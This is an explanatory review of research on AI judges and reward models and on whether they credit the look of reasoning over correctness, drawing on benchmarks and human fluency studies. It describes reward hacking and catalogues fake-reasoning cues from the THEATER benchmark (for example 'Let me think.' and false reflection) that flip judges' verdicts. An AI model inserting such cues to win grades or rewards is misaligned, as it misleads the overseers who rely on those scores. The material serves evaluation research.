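# Do AI judges reward the appearance of reasoning over its correctness?

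## How AI judges grade, and how form can be separated from correctness

An AI judge is a language model that grades the answers of another language model or a person. People grade slowly and cost money, and a simple program that looks for an exact match can only handle answers such as a number or a multiple-choice letter. A language model can grade thousands of free-text answers quickly and give reasons for each verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. However, the human raters were choosing the answer they preferred, and people can prefer a wrong answer.

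Many models now write a reasoning chain, the steps that come before or accompany an answer. A chain can be long, with numbered steps, a "therefore" on each line, and a promise to double-check the result, and still reach a wrong answer. These features make up the appearance of reasoning. If AI judges give credit for them, a model can earn better grades by adding them, without getting more answers right.

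### Where the verdicts go

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge as a function that takes one or more samples to grade and a context containing the instructions, the grading criteria and perhaps a few graded examples. It can output a score, a label, a ranking or a choice, with or without a written rationale. The model's parameters stay fixed while it grades, so the prompt must specify the whole task.

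Leaderboards are the most visible use of these verdicts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, combines nine tests in version 5.0 of its index, according to its methodology, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. At least three of the tests, which together carry 30% of the weight, rely on a language model as grader. In HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 difficult questions, the grader checks whether a free-form answer is equivalent to the right one. In GDP.pdf, which asks about long documents, it applies a rubric, and an answer must satisfy every item. FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, combines ordinary software checks with a rubric for the judge. According to Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the score is a weighted total of the rubric items, but a solution that fails any blocking item gets zero, so one mistaken verdict on a blocking item can decide the whole result.

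According to Al Masoud and colleagues, AI judges are also used to label data samples, filter out noisy ones and check annotations. The samples that pass the filter can then be used to train the next model.

In reinforcement learning, the judge's verdict becomes a reward. A model writes several answers to a problem, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A model whose scores train another model, or select among its outputs, is called a reward model, and an AI judge can serve as one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes training a model on an inexpensive judge's verdicts, then scoring the finished model with stronger judges that are too expensive to use throughout. The stronger judges are also language models, so they may share a bias with the inexpensive one. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had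 a single model write answers, judge them without an answer key, and then train to prefer the ones it had accepted.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) points out that if a grader accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, repeated feedback during training makes that kind more common. The result is reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises but performance at the task doesn't improve. This can happen even if the model doesn't set out to deceive its grader.

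### Three formats

Zheng and colleagues described three formats for AI judging in 2023, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still teaches them. In single-answer grading, the judge sees one answer and gives it an absolute mark. The guide's sample prompt tells the judge to analyze the answer step by step, then give it a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The mark can also be just "correct" or "incorrect".

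In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. Artificial Analysis used this format for GDPval-AA, a test of office work in an earlier version of its index. According to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, Google's Gemini 3 Pro compared two models' documents and spreadsheets, and Artificial Analysis converted the wins, losses and ties into chess-style Elo ratings.

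Absolute marks can miss small differences and tend to shift when someone replaces the judge. With pairwise comparison, the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models (10 models make 45 pairs, 100 make 4,950). The judge also has to pick a winner or call a tie even when both answers are wrong, so a win does not show that the judge considered the winning answer correct.

Reference-guided grading gives the judge an answer already known to be correct, so the judge mostly has to compare answers instead of working out the truth itself. According to *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), a good reference makes judges less likely to favor wordiness and irrelevant detail. But the method requires that someone has already solved the problem, and much of the appeal of AI judges is that they could grade tasks that have no known solution.

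The wording of the judge's instructions matters as much as the format. The guide's sample prompt for comparisons lists "helpfulness, accuracy, and depth of explanation" as things to consider, so a judge that prefers the more thoroughly explained of two answers is following its instructions. The criticism that judges are swayed by appearances therefore applies only where they were asked to decide whether something is correct. One way to avoid mixing these criteria is to ask separate questions. In its AA-Briefcase test, Artificial Analysis uses one comparison for the rigour of the analysis and another for the professionalism of the presentation.

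### Grading the outcome or the steps

Outcome grading checks only the final answer, while process grading checks each step. Suppose a pupil simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes, which leaves 1/4. The answer is right but the method is invalid, so outcome grading accepts the work, while process grading should reject the striking-out. If a pupil instead takes nine sound steps and then slips in the last addition, they lose all the marks under outcome grading but only a small part of them under process grading.

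The same choice arises in training. An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward is given for individual steps, often by a process reward model, which scores each step of a chain. Some grading falls between the two. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), the judge scores a student's full written solution against a reference answer, with partial credit, so it has to detect an invalid inference or a missing step even when the final answer is right.

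A judge that grades the steps, not just the final answer, reads much more of the text that can make a response look well reasoned. It might catch errors that don't show in the final answer, but it might equally be swayed more by polished writing.

### Why a preference for well-reasoned text proves nothing

A judge that grades only on correctness can still give higher marks, on average, to answers with numbered steps, because stronger models tend to lay out their steps and are also right more often. Finding this pattern in an archive of, say, 10,000 graded answers therefore doesn't show that the judge favors numbered steps.

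Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, put the point in the language of causal inference. Let R be the score and W an attribute of the text, equal to 1 if the attribute is present and 0 if it is absent. The archive yields the difference between two averages:

E[R | W = 1] − E[R | W = 0]

What a critic of AI judges needs is the average change in score when the attribute changes and the rest of the answer stays the same:

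E[R(Y(1)) − R(Y(0))]

Here Y(1) and Y(0) are two versions of one answer, with and without the attribute. The two quantities can differ widely. In an example from Reber and colleagues, if negative texts in a data set happen to contain more typos, a reward model that penalizes typos will appear to penalize negativity, even if negativity itself has no effect on its scores.

When neat answers are usually right, a judge could score well on an ordinary test set by grading on neatness alone. High agreement with the answer key on such a set is therefore weak evidence that the judge checks whether answers are correct.

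### Matched pairs

Experimenters can break the correlation between form and correctness by varying one while holding the other fixed. They can, for instance, give the same wrong answer a more careful-looking layout. If its score changes, form has an effect of its own. To test for correctness, they can plant an error in a sound answer and leave everything else alone. A change in score then shows that the judge is responding to at least some of the substance.

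*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models with answers that vary in both form and correctness. For questions in chat, code and mathematics, the right and wrong answers both come from GPT-4o, so a reward model cannot identify the wrong one by which model wrote it. In one example, the right answer describes Schrödinger's cat as a thought experiment that illustrates quantum superposition. A wrong answer changes only the word "superposition" to "entanglement". A longer wrong answer keeps the error and adds an academic-sounding clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics.

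Every right and every wrong answer then appears in three styles: short, long in plain text, and long with headings and similar formatting. This gives nine pairings of a right answer with a wrong one. The styles match in three pairings, the right answer has the more elaborate style in three (easy for a grader that relies on style), and the wrong answer has it in the other three (hard for such a grader). The underlying mistake stays the same throughout, so the gap in accuracy between the easy and hard pairings measures how much style influences the grader. According to *Patterning in Practice* (2026), which still uses the benchmark, a reward model that judges by content should score highly on all three sets, while one that judges by form will do well on the easy pairings and may fall below 50%, the level of guessing, on the hard ones.

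In practice, a rewrite meant to change one attribute of a text can change others. The short right answers to the chat questions average 40 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), against 351 for the long plain ones, and the long versions presumably contain more facts as well as more words. A language model that rewrites a text will also often make unintended changes, such as correcting the spelling. Reber and colleagues deal with this by rewriting twice. They change the attribute, change it back, and compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Both rewrites then have the corrected spelling, so its effect on the score cancels. This works if the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and if their effect on the score adds to that of the attribute.

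Form is harder to separate from correctness in reasoning chains, because the steps are also evidence for the answer. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, had judges grade the same answers with and without the chain that led to them. The answer's correctness stays fixed, but the chain adds both information and polish, and either could change the verdict. They therefore also inserted true but irrelevant statements into the chains, which disrupts the flow without adding an error. Replacing those statements with false ones adds an error while disrupting the flow about as much.

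### Measuring a judge's mistakes

Suppose the judge must accept or reject each answer. Its accuracy is the share of its verdicts that are right, and its pass rate is the share of all answers it accepts. Its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false-negative rate is the share of correct answers it rejects.

A judge's rates of accepting wrong answers and rejecting correct ones can differ widely. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, cites a reward model that accepted only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. The denominators of reported rates also matter. Tu and colleagues' table gives wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers rather than of wrong answers alone. One judge's figure of 38.2%, on a set where 76.8% of the answers were wrong, therefore corresponds to a false-positive rate of about 50%.

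An invented example shows how the measures interact. A model answers 100 questions and gets 30 right. A judge grades the answers once on their own and once with the reasoning attached.

| | Answer alone | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (of 30) | 21 | 27 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 70) | 14 | 35 |
| Pass rate | 35% | 62% |
| Accuracy | 77% | 62% |
| False-negative rate | 30% | 10% |
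| False-positive rate | 20% | 50% |

Anyone who tested this judge only on correct answers would report an improvement, since agreement on them rises from 70% to 90%. Meanwhile the judge has become much worse at rejecting wrong answers. Zhou gives the exact relation between the pass rate and the truth. If c is the share of answers that are correct, then

pass rate − c = (1 − c) × false-positive rate − c × false-negative rate

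With the answer alone, the excess is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.3, or 5 percentage points. With reasoning, it is 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.1, or 32 points. On a leaderboard, two equally good models could score 35 and 62 because only one shows its reasoning. In training, the judge would reward 62 of every 100 answers, and 35 of those 62 would be wrong. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from training runs on programming tasks, where a judge that readily accepted correct programs did not necessarily provide useful rewards.

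Accuracy fell in this example only because most of the answers were wrong. If 90 of 100 answers were correct and the judge's error rates were the same as before, attaching the reasoning would raise its accuracy from 71% to 86%. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend a measure that does not depend on the mix of correct and wrong answers: the average of the acceptance rate on correct answers and the rejection rate on wrong ones. In this example it falls from 75% to 70% for both sets of answers. They also show that the difference between two models in the judge's scores equals the true difference multiplied by the gap between the judge's acceptance rates on correct and wrong answers. A real lead of 10 points would appear as 5 points without reasoning and 4 with it.

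If a judge's error rates are known, its average score can be corrected. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adopts a correction that subtracts the false-positive rate from the pass rate, then divides by the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate. With a pass rate of 62%, a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 50%, this gives (0.62 − 0.50) / (0.90 − 0.50) = 0.30, the true rate. The correction can fix a leaderboard score, but it doesn't help training, which uses the individual verdicts, because it leaves the errors in those verdicts unchanged.

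Even so, the table does not show that form swayed the judge. Acceptance rose for both right and wrong answers, which would also happen if the judge became more lenient, and the judge may have responded to the content of the attached reasoning as well as its style. A proper test has two parts. The first makes wrong answers look better reasoned, without adding anything that bears on their truth, and checks whether the false-positive rate rises. The second puts an error into a sound chain of reasoning without changing its appearance, and checks whether acceptance falls and how the size of that effect compares with the first.

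One position is that AI judges respond to form, so careful-looking text gets both strong and weak judges to accept wrong answers. The other is that judges use reasoning as evidence, and that reasoning misleads only weak judges, which cannot check the steps.

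## What research on human judgement predicts

Psychologists have studied how people decide whether to believe something they cannot check. Many of the experiments use matched pairs, such as the same claim shown in two colors, or the same bad explanation with and without a technical term. The results suggest which features of a text might sway an AI judge, especially one that learned from human ratings.

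### Ease of reading and judged truth

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information. Schwarz and colleagues (2020) distinguish perceptual fluency, which is how easily a person makes out a word or an image, from how easily the person works out what it means.

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether being easier to read is enough to make a claim seem truer. They had 229 undergraduates judge 32 statements of the form "Osorno is in Chile", half about well-known cities and half about obscure ones. Some statements appeared in blue or red, which stand out against a white screen, and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true about as often as chance would predict, and the easier ones significantly more often. The color of a statement has no bearing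 on whether it is true, so this was an effect of form alone. The effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations.

Repetition has a larger effect. Dechêne and colleagues' meta-analysis of 70 studies found an effect of 0.49 standard deviations. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, describe the classic experiment, which Hasher and colleagues published in 1977. People rated the truth of forty statements, some true and some false, and later rated a second set of forty, twenty of which were repeats. They rated the repeats as more likely to be true than the new statements. In a later experiment, Begg and colleagues told people that every statement in a man's voice was true and every statement in a woman's voice was false, or the other way round. Afterwards, people were still more likely to believe the statements labeled false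 than statements they had never heard.

People also find a claim more convincing when it rhymes. "Birds of a feather flock together" persuades them more than "Birds of a feather flock conjointly", which makes the same claim. According to Reber and Unkelbach, people seem unable to tell why a statement is easy to process, so clear print, repetition, rhyme and a coherent text have much the same effect. The effect is strongest when the ease is unexpected, for example when a very readable statement follows several less readable ones.

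### When fluency is a good guide to truth

Reber and Unkelbach argue that it is often reasonable to believe a claim because it is easy to read, since most of the statements people come across are true. People could state any number of false heights for the Great Pyramid but only one true one, so they should hear the true one more often than any other. Speakers also usually say what they believe.

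The argument uses Bayes' theorem:

P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false)]

Here P(true) is the share of true statements among those a person has encountered. Reber and Unkelbach assume that repetition makes true and false statements equally fluent. The fluency terms then cancel, and P(true | fluent) equals P(true). If more than half of the statements a person has encountered are true, a fluent statement is more likely to be true than false, and relying on fluency is more accurate than guessing.

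Suppose 90% of the fluent statements are true and a person believes 60% of them, regardless of which are true. The 60% figure is close to the 58.7% that Unkelbach and Stahl observed for repeated statements in an experiment with 71 students. The person would be right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. If none of the fluent statements were true, the person would be right 40% of the time.

But if true and false statements are equally fluent, fluency cannot help anyone tell them apart. In the example, a person who simply believed everything familiar would be right 90% of the time, because 90% of it is true. A judge needs more than this. It has to separate right answers from wrong ones, so what matters is whether right answers are fluent more often than wrong ones. Writing the theorem as odds makes this visible:

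P(true | fluent) / P(false | fluent) = [P(fluent | true) / P(fluent | false)] × [P(true) / P(false)]

The first ratio on the right measures how informative fluency is. Fluency is evidence of truth when the ratio is above 1, evidence of error when it is below 1, and no evidence either way when it equals 1.

Suppose a model answers 30 of 100 questions correctly, and a judge accepts every answer that looks well reasoned.

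| Right answers that look well reasoned | Wrong answers that look well reasoned | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 46% |
| 90% | 90% | 30% |
| 60% | 80% | 24% |

In the first row, looking well reasoned is evidence that an answer is right, raising the probability from 30% to 46%. The judge still accepts more wrong answers than right ones, because the model is usually wrong. In the second row, the model writes everything equally well, so its style doesn't help the judge tell right answers from wrong ones. The third row could arise if training had led the model to present answers better when it was likely to get them wrong.

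A reviewer of Reber and Unkelbach's paper showed that the chance of a fluent statement being true depends heavily on the share of all statements that are true. The reviewer counted every possible statement, including those a person has never met, and supposed that one in 1,000 is true. If a third of the true statements and one in 1,000 of the false ones are fluent, a fluent statement has a one-in-four chance of being true. Fluency is highly informative in that example, since it raises the chance from 0.1% to 25%, but anyone who believed fluent statements would usually be wrong.

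Relying on fluency also fails when someone produces it on purpose. Reber and Unkelbach cite advertisers and political campaigners, who can repeat a false claim until it feels familiar. Distrusting the source only partly protects people, because they may forget where they heard a claim before they forget the claim itself.

People can learn to treat fluency as a sign that a statement is false. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach, participants first saw statements they already knew to be true or false. For one group, the true statements were easy to read and the false ones hard to read, and these participants went on to believe easy-to-read statements about unfamiliar matters. For another group the pairing was reversed, and these participants went on to believe the hard-to-read ones. Participants who had learned to distrust clear print also distrusted repeated statements. People therefore seem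 to trust fluent statements because experience has taught them that such statements are usually true.

### Why an empty explanation can satisfy

Explanation satisfaction is how good or complete an explanation feels to the person receiving it, whether or not it is sound. It differs from fluency because people can be satisfied by an explanation they find hard to follow.

The best-known experiments are by Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008). *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* describes how participants read about a psychological finding and then rated an explanation of it. Good explanations gave a mechanism, while bad ones restated the finding in other words. Half of each kind also contained irrelevant neuroscience. One finding was that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it (the "curse of knowledge"). The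 bad explanation was that people make more mistakes when they have to judge what others know. The neuroscience version added that brain scans point to a frontal-lobe circuit involved in self-knowledge, which doesn't explain the mistakes.

Adding irrelevant neuroscience made bad explanations more appealing to novices but not to experts, so *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* describes the effect as occurring in people without advanced training.

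Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015), in *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing*, point out flaws in the original design. The neuroscience versions were longer, and the extra words interrupted the explanation and split up the sentence that revealed its circularity, so readers may have missed the flaw. In four experiments with 385 students, the researchers moved the irrelevant neuroscience sentence to the end. It still raised ratings, this time for good explanations as well as circular ones. Irrelevant material from social science and from other natural sciences had less effect, so length alone cannot account for the result. The researchers suggest that people think of the brain as the best explanation for anything the mind does.

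Pictures of brains made no further difference. Farah and Hook, in *The Seductive Allure of "Seductive Allure"*, also found little support for the idea that brain images are unusually persuasive. The content of the added words seems to matter more than how scientific the page looks.

Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that general reasoning skill did not protect the students. Those who did well on logic problems and on puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong were just as susceptible. The first experiment also included 27 students from a physiological psychology course, who responded no differently from the introductory class. If experts resist because they know the subject well, a modest amount of coursework may not be enough.

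Cruz and Lombrozo, in *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, studied technical vocabulary more generally, in nine experiments with 6,698 participants. One circular explanation of why some candy gives off light when crushed was that crushing it "can result in visible light". The jargon version added that "charged leptons collide", but didn't explain how this produces light.

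Adding jargon to a circular explanation raised satisfaction by about 0.7 points on a 7-point scale. Replacing ordinary words with jargon, which kept the length about the same, raised it by 0.4 points. In complete explanations, which spelled out each step from cause to effect, adding jargon made no detectable difference, and replacing ordinary words with it lowered satisfaction by about 0.4 points. A circular explanation with added jargon still averaged only about 3.5, well below the 4.4 for a complete explanation in plain words. If AI judges behave the same way, jargon would seldom make an empty answer beat a good one in a pairwise comparison, but it could lift more empty answers above a pass mark.

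Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the jargon fills it. Consistent with this, participants reported smaller gaps when a circular explanation contained jargon, and this statistically accounted for part of the rise in satisfaction. The effect persisted when the terms were made up, such as "dryholysis" in place of "hydrolysis", so participants cannot have been relying on what the words meant. The writer's perceived expertise does not seem to explain the effect on its own, because jargon also made writers of complete explanations seem more expert without raising satisfaction.

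Jargon had less effect when participants did an exercise that showed them what the circular explanation left out. After trying to write their own explanation, they rated the circular explanation with jargon about 0.4 points lower. A follow-up question that the circular explanation could not help them answer also reduced the advantage of jargon.

### Effort as a sign of quality

Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) proposed that people judge the quality of a work partly by the effort that went into it, a shortcut known as the effort heuristic. Their participants rated a poem or a painting higher when they believed it had taken longer to make.

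Later evidence is mixed. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a register of replications, lists a 2023 attempt by Ziano and colleagues that reproduced the result for the painting but not for the poem. A revised attempt at the poem had mixed results.

The effect also depends on what people believe about effort. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, prompted some participants to think that good art takes effort and others to think that it takes talent. Only the first group inferred high quality from high effort. In three experiments reported in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, however, undergraduates rated amateurs' everyday drawings as less creative when the drawings had supposedly taken more effort.

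A reasoning chain can display effort through its length or through remarks such as "let me check that again". Treating effort as a sign of quality makes some sense when a person did the work, because few people spend 20 hours on something without trying to do it well. But a model can write that it has checked a result without checking it, so such a remark is much weaker evidence of quality than a person's hours of work.

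### Longer explanations from a language model

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to an AI judge's situation, because its participants assessed answers written by language models. The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions were either trivia or multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o wrote the explanations, so the results might differ for current models.

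Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones using the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 0.59 to 0.60. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored 0.75 to 0.78, so these probabilities contained information about reliability that readers could not get from the explanations.

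A second experiment compared long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short explanations (24 to 34 words) and no explanation, in which about nine words gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident with long explanations than with short ones, and least confident with none. But longer explanations did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that was not statistically significant.

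In the earlier example, longer explanations would raise acceptance of both right and wrong answers. The participants had little else to judge the answers by. In the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the same answer as the model 82% of the time. With GPT-3.5, they got 51% of the questions right, compared with 52% for the model alone.

The explanations also varied in how confident they sounded. Compared with "I am somewhat sure", "I am not sure" lowered people's confidence and "I am sure" raised it. The wording in this experiment was unrelated to the model's actual confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues analyzed only the cases where the two happened to match, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is much as Reber and Unkelbach's argument would suggest, since in those cases the phrases tracked the model's chance of being right.

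### Six predictions for AI judges

If AI judges respond to text as people do, they should show the following pattern.

1. They give credit for visible steps and lists. According to *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena*, people prefer explanations that mention more causes, and a clear layout makes a text easier to follow. None of these experiments varied numbering or lists on their own, however, so this prediction has the least direct support.

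2. They give credit for length, even when the extra words don't help to settle whether the answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues' results support this directly.

3. They give credit for phrases that signal effort or reflection, such as "let me verify this". The support is weaker here, given the mixed record of the effort heuristic. Phrases that admit doubt should lower the score.

4. They give credit for technical vocabulary, mainly in answers with a gap in the reasoning. In a complete answer, jargon should make little difference or even lower the score.

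5. They give credit for coherence, even when the reasoning starts from a false premise. A coherent text is easier to process, and true statements have to be consistent with one another. False statements can be consistent too. A proof that starts by assuming that 91 is prime (it is 7 × 13) can follow correctly from one line to the next and still reach a false conclusion.

6. All these effects are smaller in judges that know the subject. People fall back on fluency and jargon when they cannot assess the content, and experts resisted irrelevant neuroscience. Skill at logic puzzles gave no such protection, so a judge that reasons well in general might still be easy to mislead in a field it doesn't know.

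### Does the analogy hold?

A language model has no feeling of ease, which may be essential to people's trust in fluent text. Topolinski and Strack propose that unexpectedly fluent processing triggers a brief positive feeling, which people use to make intuitive judgements. When people read three words that belong together, their smiling muscles become more active and their frowning muscles relax, even if the change is too slight to see. *Is it all about the feeling?* raises the possibility that judgements of truth work in a similar way. If they do, an AI judge lacks the mechanism that makes people trust fluent text, though two other mechanisms could still lead it to favour such text.

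The first is how probable the judge finds the text. A language model assigns each token a probability based on the tokens before it. Familiar phrases, repeated statements and coherent passages have high probabilities, and people also find them fluent. If a high average probability made the judge more likely to accept an answer, the judge would favor coherent reasoning, conventional layouts and stock phrases such as "let me double-check", as in predictions 1, 3 and 5. This explains a preference for length less well, because a long text is not necessarily more predictable per word. Technical vocabulary should count against an answer, because rare terms are less predictable. Fluency does not explain why jargon appeals to people either. Cruz and Lombrozo's participants generally found explanations with jargon harder to understand, including some they found more satisfying.

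An AI judge's verdict need not depend on how predictable the text is. For example, "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" is a very predictable sentence, but a model can still classify it as a myth. Human experiments on fluency cannot show whether predictability influences an AI judge's verdicts.

The second mechanism is learning from human ratings. Developers often ask people to choose between two answers, train a reward model to predict their choices, and use it to train a language model. If the raters tended to choose the longer of two equally correct answers, the reward model would learn to reward length. The language model could learn the same preference and apply it when it later serves as a judge. This mechanism requires only consistent preferences among raters, not a feeling of ease. Cruz and Lombrozo also suggest that language models may pick up from their training data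 the cues that the public relies on, including jargon. They were discussing how models write explanations, but a model that grades explanations could pick up the same cues.

If learning from ratings is the only mechanism, the predictions about steps, length, effort and jargon all still hold, because raters can see these features and may reward them. The strength of the effects would depend on who the raters were and what they were rating. Specialists with time to check the answers would pass on fewer of these preferences than members of the public with a minute for each one. People gave credit for jargon only when an explanation was circular, but a reward model might learn to give credit for it in any explanation.

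The prediction about coherence partly holds. Raters who cannot spot a false premise would reward a coherent argument built on it, and a judge trained on their ratings could learn to do the same. The judge would instead learn to look for such errors if the raters spotted them and marked the answers down.

The prediction about knowledge is the least certain. An expert who rates an explanation can draw on knowledge of the subject instead of judging by style. An AI judge may know the subject better than the people whose ratings it was trained on and still have learned their preferences. Its knowledge would reduce the effect only if it used that knowledge when grading, which training on lay ratings might not encourage. Training on answers known to be right or wrong could encourage it. If polished answers in the training data were wrong as often as plain ones, training would not reward the judge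 for favoring polish. If they were wrong more often, the judge could learn to distrust polish, as Unkelbach's participants learned to distrust clear print.

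## The case that judges reward the look of reasoning

The phrase "let me think" contains no information about which answer is right, so an AI judge that changes its verdict because someone added it to the text being graded is not judging by correctness alone. The case against AI judges rests on experiments in which researchers add text that imitates reasoning and count the wrong verdicts. In 2025 one group tested six kinds of imitation reasoning on 17 judges. Another group traced a failed training run to a judge that accepted "Thought process:" as a correct solution to almost any problem.

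### Six kinds of fake reasoning

In *Towards Evaluating Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called THEATER. A judge sees a question with two candidate answers and picks the better one. It then judges the same question and answers again with some fake reasoning added to the prompt.

| Cue | Position in the prompt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Between the answers | "wait... wait..." |
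| Thinking | Between the answers | "Let me think." |
| Reconsidering | Between the answers | "However, on the second thought." |
| Shallow reasoning | After both answers | A line saying that most experts favor the wrong answer |
| Deep reasoning | After both answers | Two to four sentences of analysis that end in favor of the wrong answer |
| Fake reflection | After both answers | A first impression that the right answer is correct, then a change of mind |

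Four of the data sets contain pairs of answers, one of which is preferred. In one of these data sets, Truthy-DPO, the paired answers differ in factual accuracy. The other four data sets contain exam questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology, each with the correct answer and one wrong answer picked at random. Every data set has 100 questions.

Wang and colleagues tested judges from DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI. Ten were reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, o1 and GPT-5, and seven were standard models, including GPT-4o. The newest were released in August 2025, so the scores don't describe current judges. The researchers measured accuracy and a "robustness rate", the share of verdicts that stayed the same after they added the cue.

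The short phrases lowered the accuracy of nearly every judge on the preference data. Wang and colleagues report average drops of 10% to 15% where judges were most vulnerable, and 2% to 9% on the factual questions. On preference data, o1's accuracy fell from 79% to 65%.

Most of the averages appear to be relative changes, so the drops in percentage points are smaller. On Truthy-DPO, for example, standard models fell from 65% to about 56%, a 9-point drop that the paper reports as 14%. Reasoning models fell from 63% to 57%.

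Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are the more vulnerable of the two groups. They suggest that training a model to write long reasoning chains may also teach it to overvalue the wording and structure that signal careful thought. If so, replacing an ordinary judge with a reasoning model would make the problem worse. In contrast, *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* reports that judges that reasoned first were more robust to every bias in the test.

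### What the short phrases show

In all the tests with short phrases, the wrong answer came second. A judge that favored the second answer would therefore lose accuracy, whether or not it treated the phrase as reasoning.

Some of these judges already have strong preferences about the order of the answers. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study by much the same team, tested judges without any cue. On one preference data set, DeepSeek-R1 chose the better answer 60% of the time when it came first and 85% when it came second. For DeepSeek-V3, a standard model, the figures were 39% and 93%. GPT-4o favored the first position, with 84% and 70%. These gaps are mostly larger than the effect of the phrases, and a phrase that breaks up the prompt might strengthen or weaken a preference for one position.

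Another problem is that "However, on the second thought" comes directly after the first answer, so a judge could read it as the writer taking that answer back. That would be a fair reason to trust the answer less. The standard models' results fit this reading. On the chemistry questions, their accuracy fell from 78% to 67% after "on the second thought", but only to 76% after "let me think".

Putting the right answer second in half the questions would have helped, because a judge drawn to whatever follows a phrase like "let me think" would then gain accuracy on that half. But even this would not show that judges give an answer credit for containing such phrases, because in THEATER the phrase is not part of either answer, as it would be in a real reasoning chain.

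The evidence that reasoning models are more vulnerable comes mainly from how often they changed their verdicts. On Truthy-DPO they changed 45% of them, compared with 35% for standard models. Their accuracy fell by 6 points, so out of every 100 verdicts, about 26 must have gone from right to wrong and about 20 from wrong to right, away from the answer that followed the phrase. For standard models the same calculation gives 22 and 13, a larger net shift toward the wrong answer. The reasoning models' verdicts were less stable, but the phrases did not shift them further toward the wrong answer than they shifted those of standard models.

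Some of this instability is probably due to chance rather than the phrases. Wang and colleagues ran the judges at a temperature of 0.7, a setting that makes outputs partly random, so a judge could give a different verdict on the same question asked twice. They don't report how often verdicts changed without a cue.

Results were uneven in a smaller test on 100 history questions. Adding "let me think" lowered o1-mini's score by 10 points, o1's by 6 and GPT-4o's by 1. It raised DeepSeek-R1's score by 4 points and that of its 70-billion-parameter version by 3. With 100 questions, a change of 3 or 4 points is only three or four verdicts.

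THEATER's results for the short phrases also differ between tables. On Truthy-DPO, reasoning models average about 57% with the phrases in one table and about 68% in another. They scored 63% without any cue, so the second figure would mean the phrases did no harm. Part of the gap comes from o1-mini, which scores an implausible 97% to 99% in the second table, but the other nine models still average about 64% or 65% there.

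Wang and colleagues looked for a mechanism in the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B wrote before their verdicts. When the prompt included a short phrase, the models expressed less doubt and more confidence. In one example, the question is whether the deep web consists mostly of illegal content. With "wait" in the prompt, DeepSeek-R1 wrote 253 words instead of 291 and hedged less, but still correctly concluded that most of the content is legal. The QwQ-32B example, about the role of proteins, also ends on the right answer. These examples show a change in tone, which can happen without a change in the verdict.

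### Arguments for the wrong answer

The longer cues had a much larger effect. On the chemistry questions, standard models were right about 78% of the time without a cue and only 39% to 43% of the time after one of the longer cues. Reasoning models fell from 76% to between 55% and 59%. The comparison is rough because Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of the answers in the tests with longer cues but kept it fixed in the tests without a cue. Still, order is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

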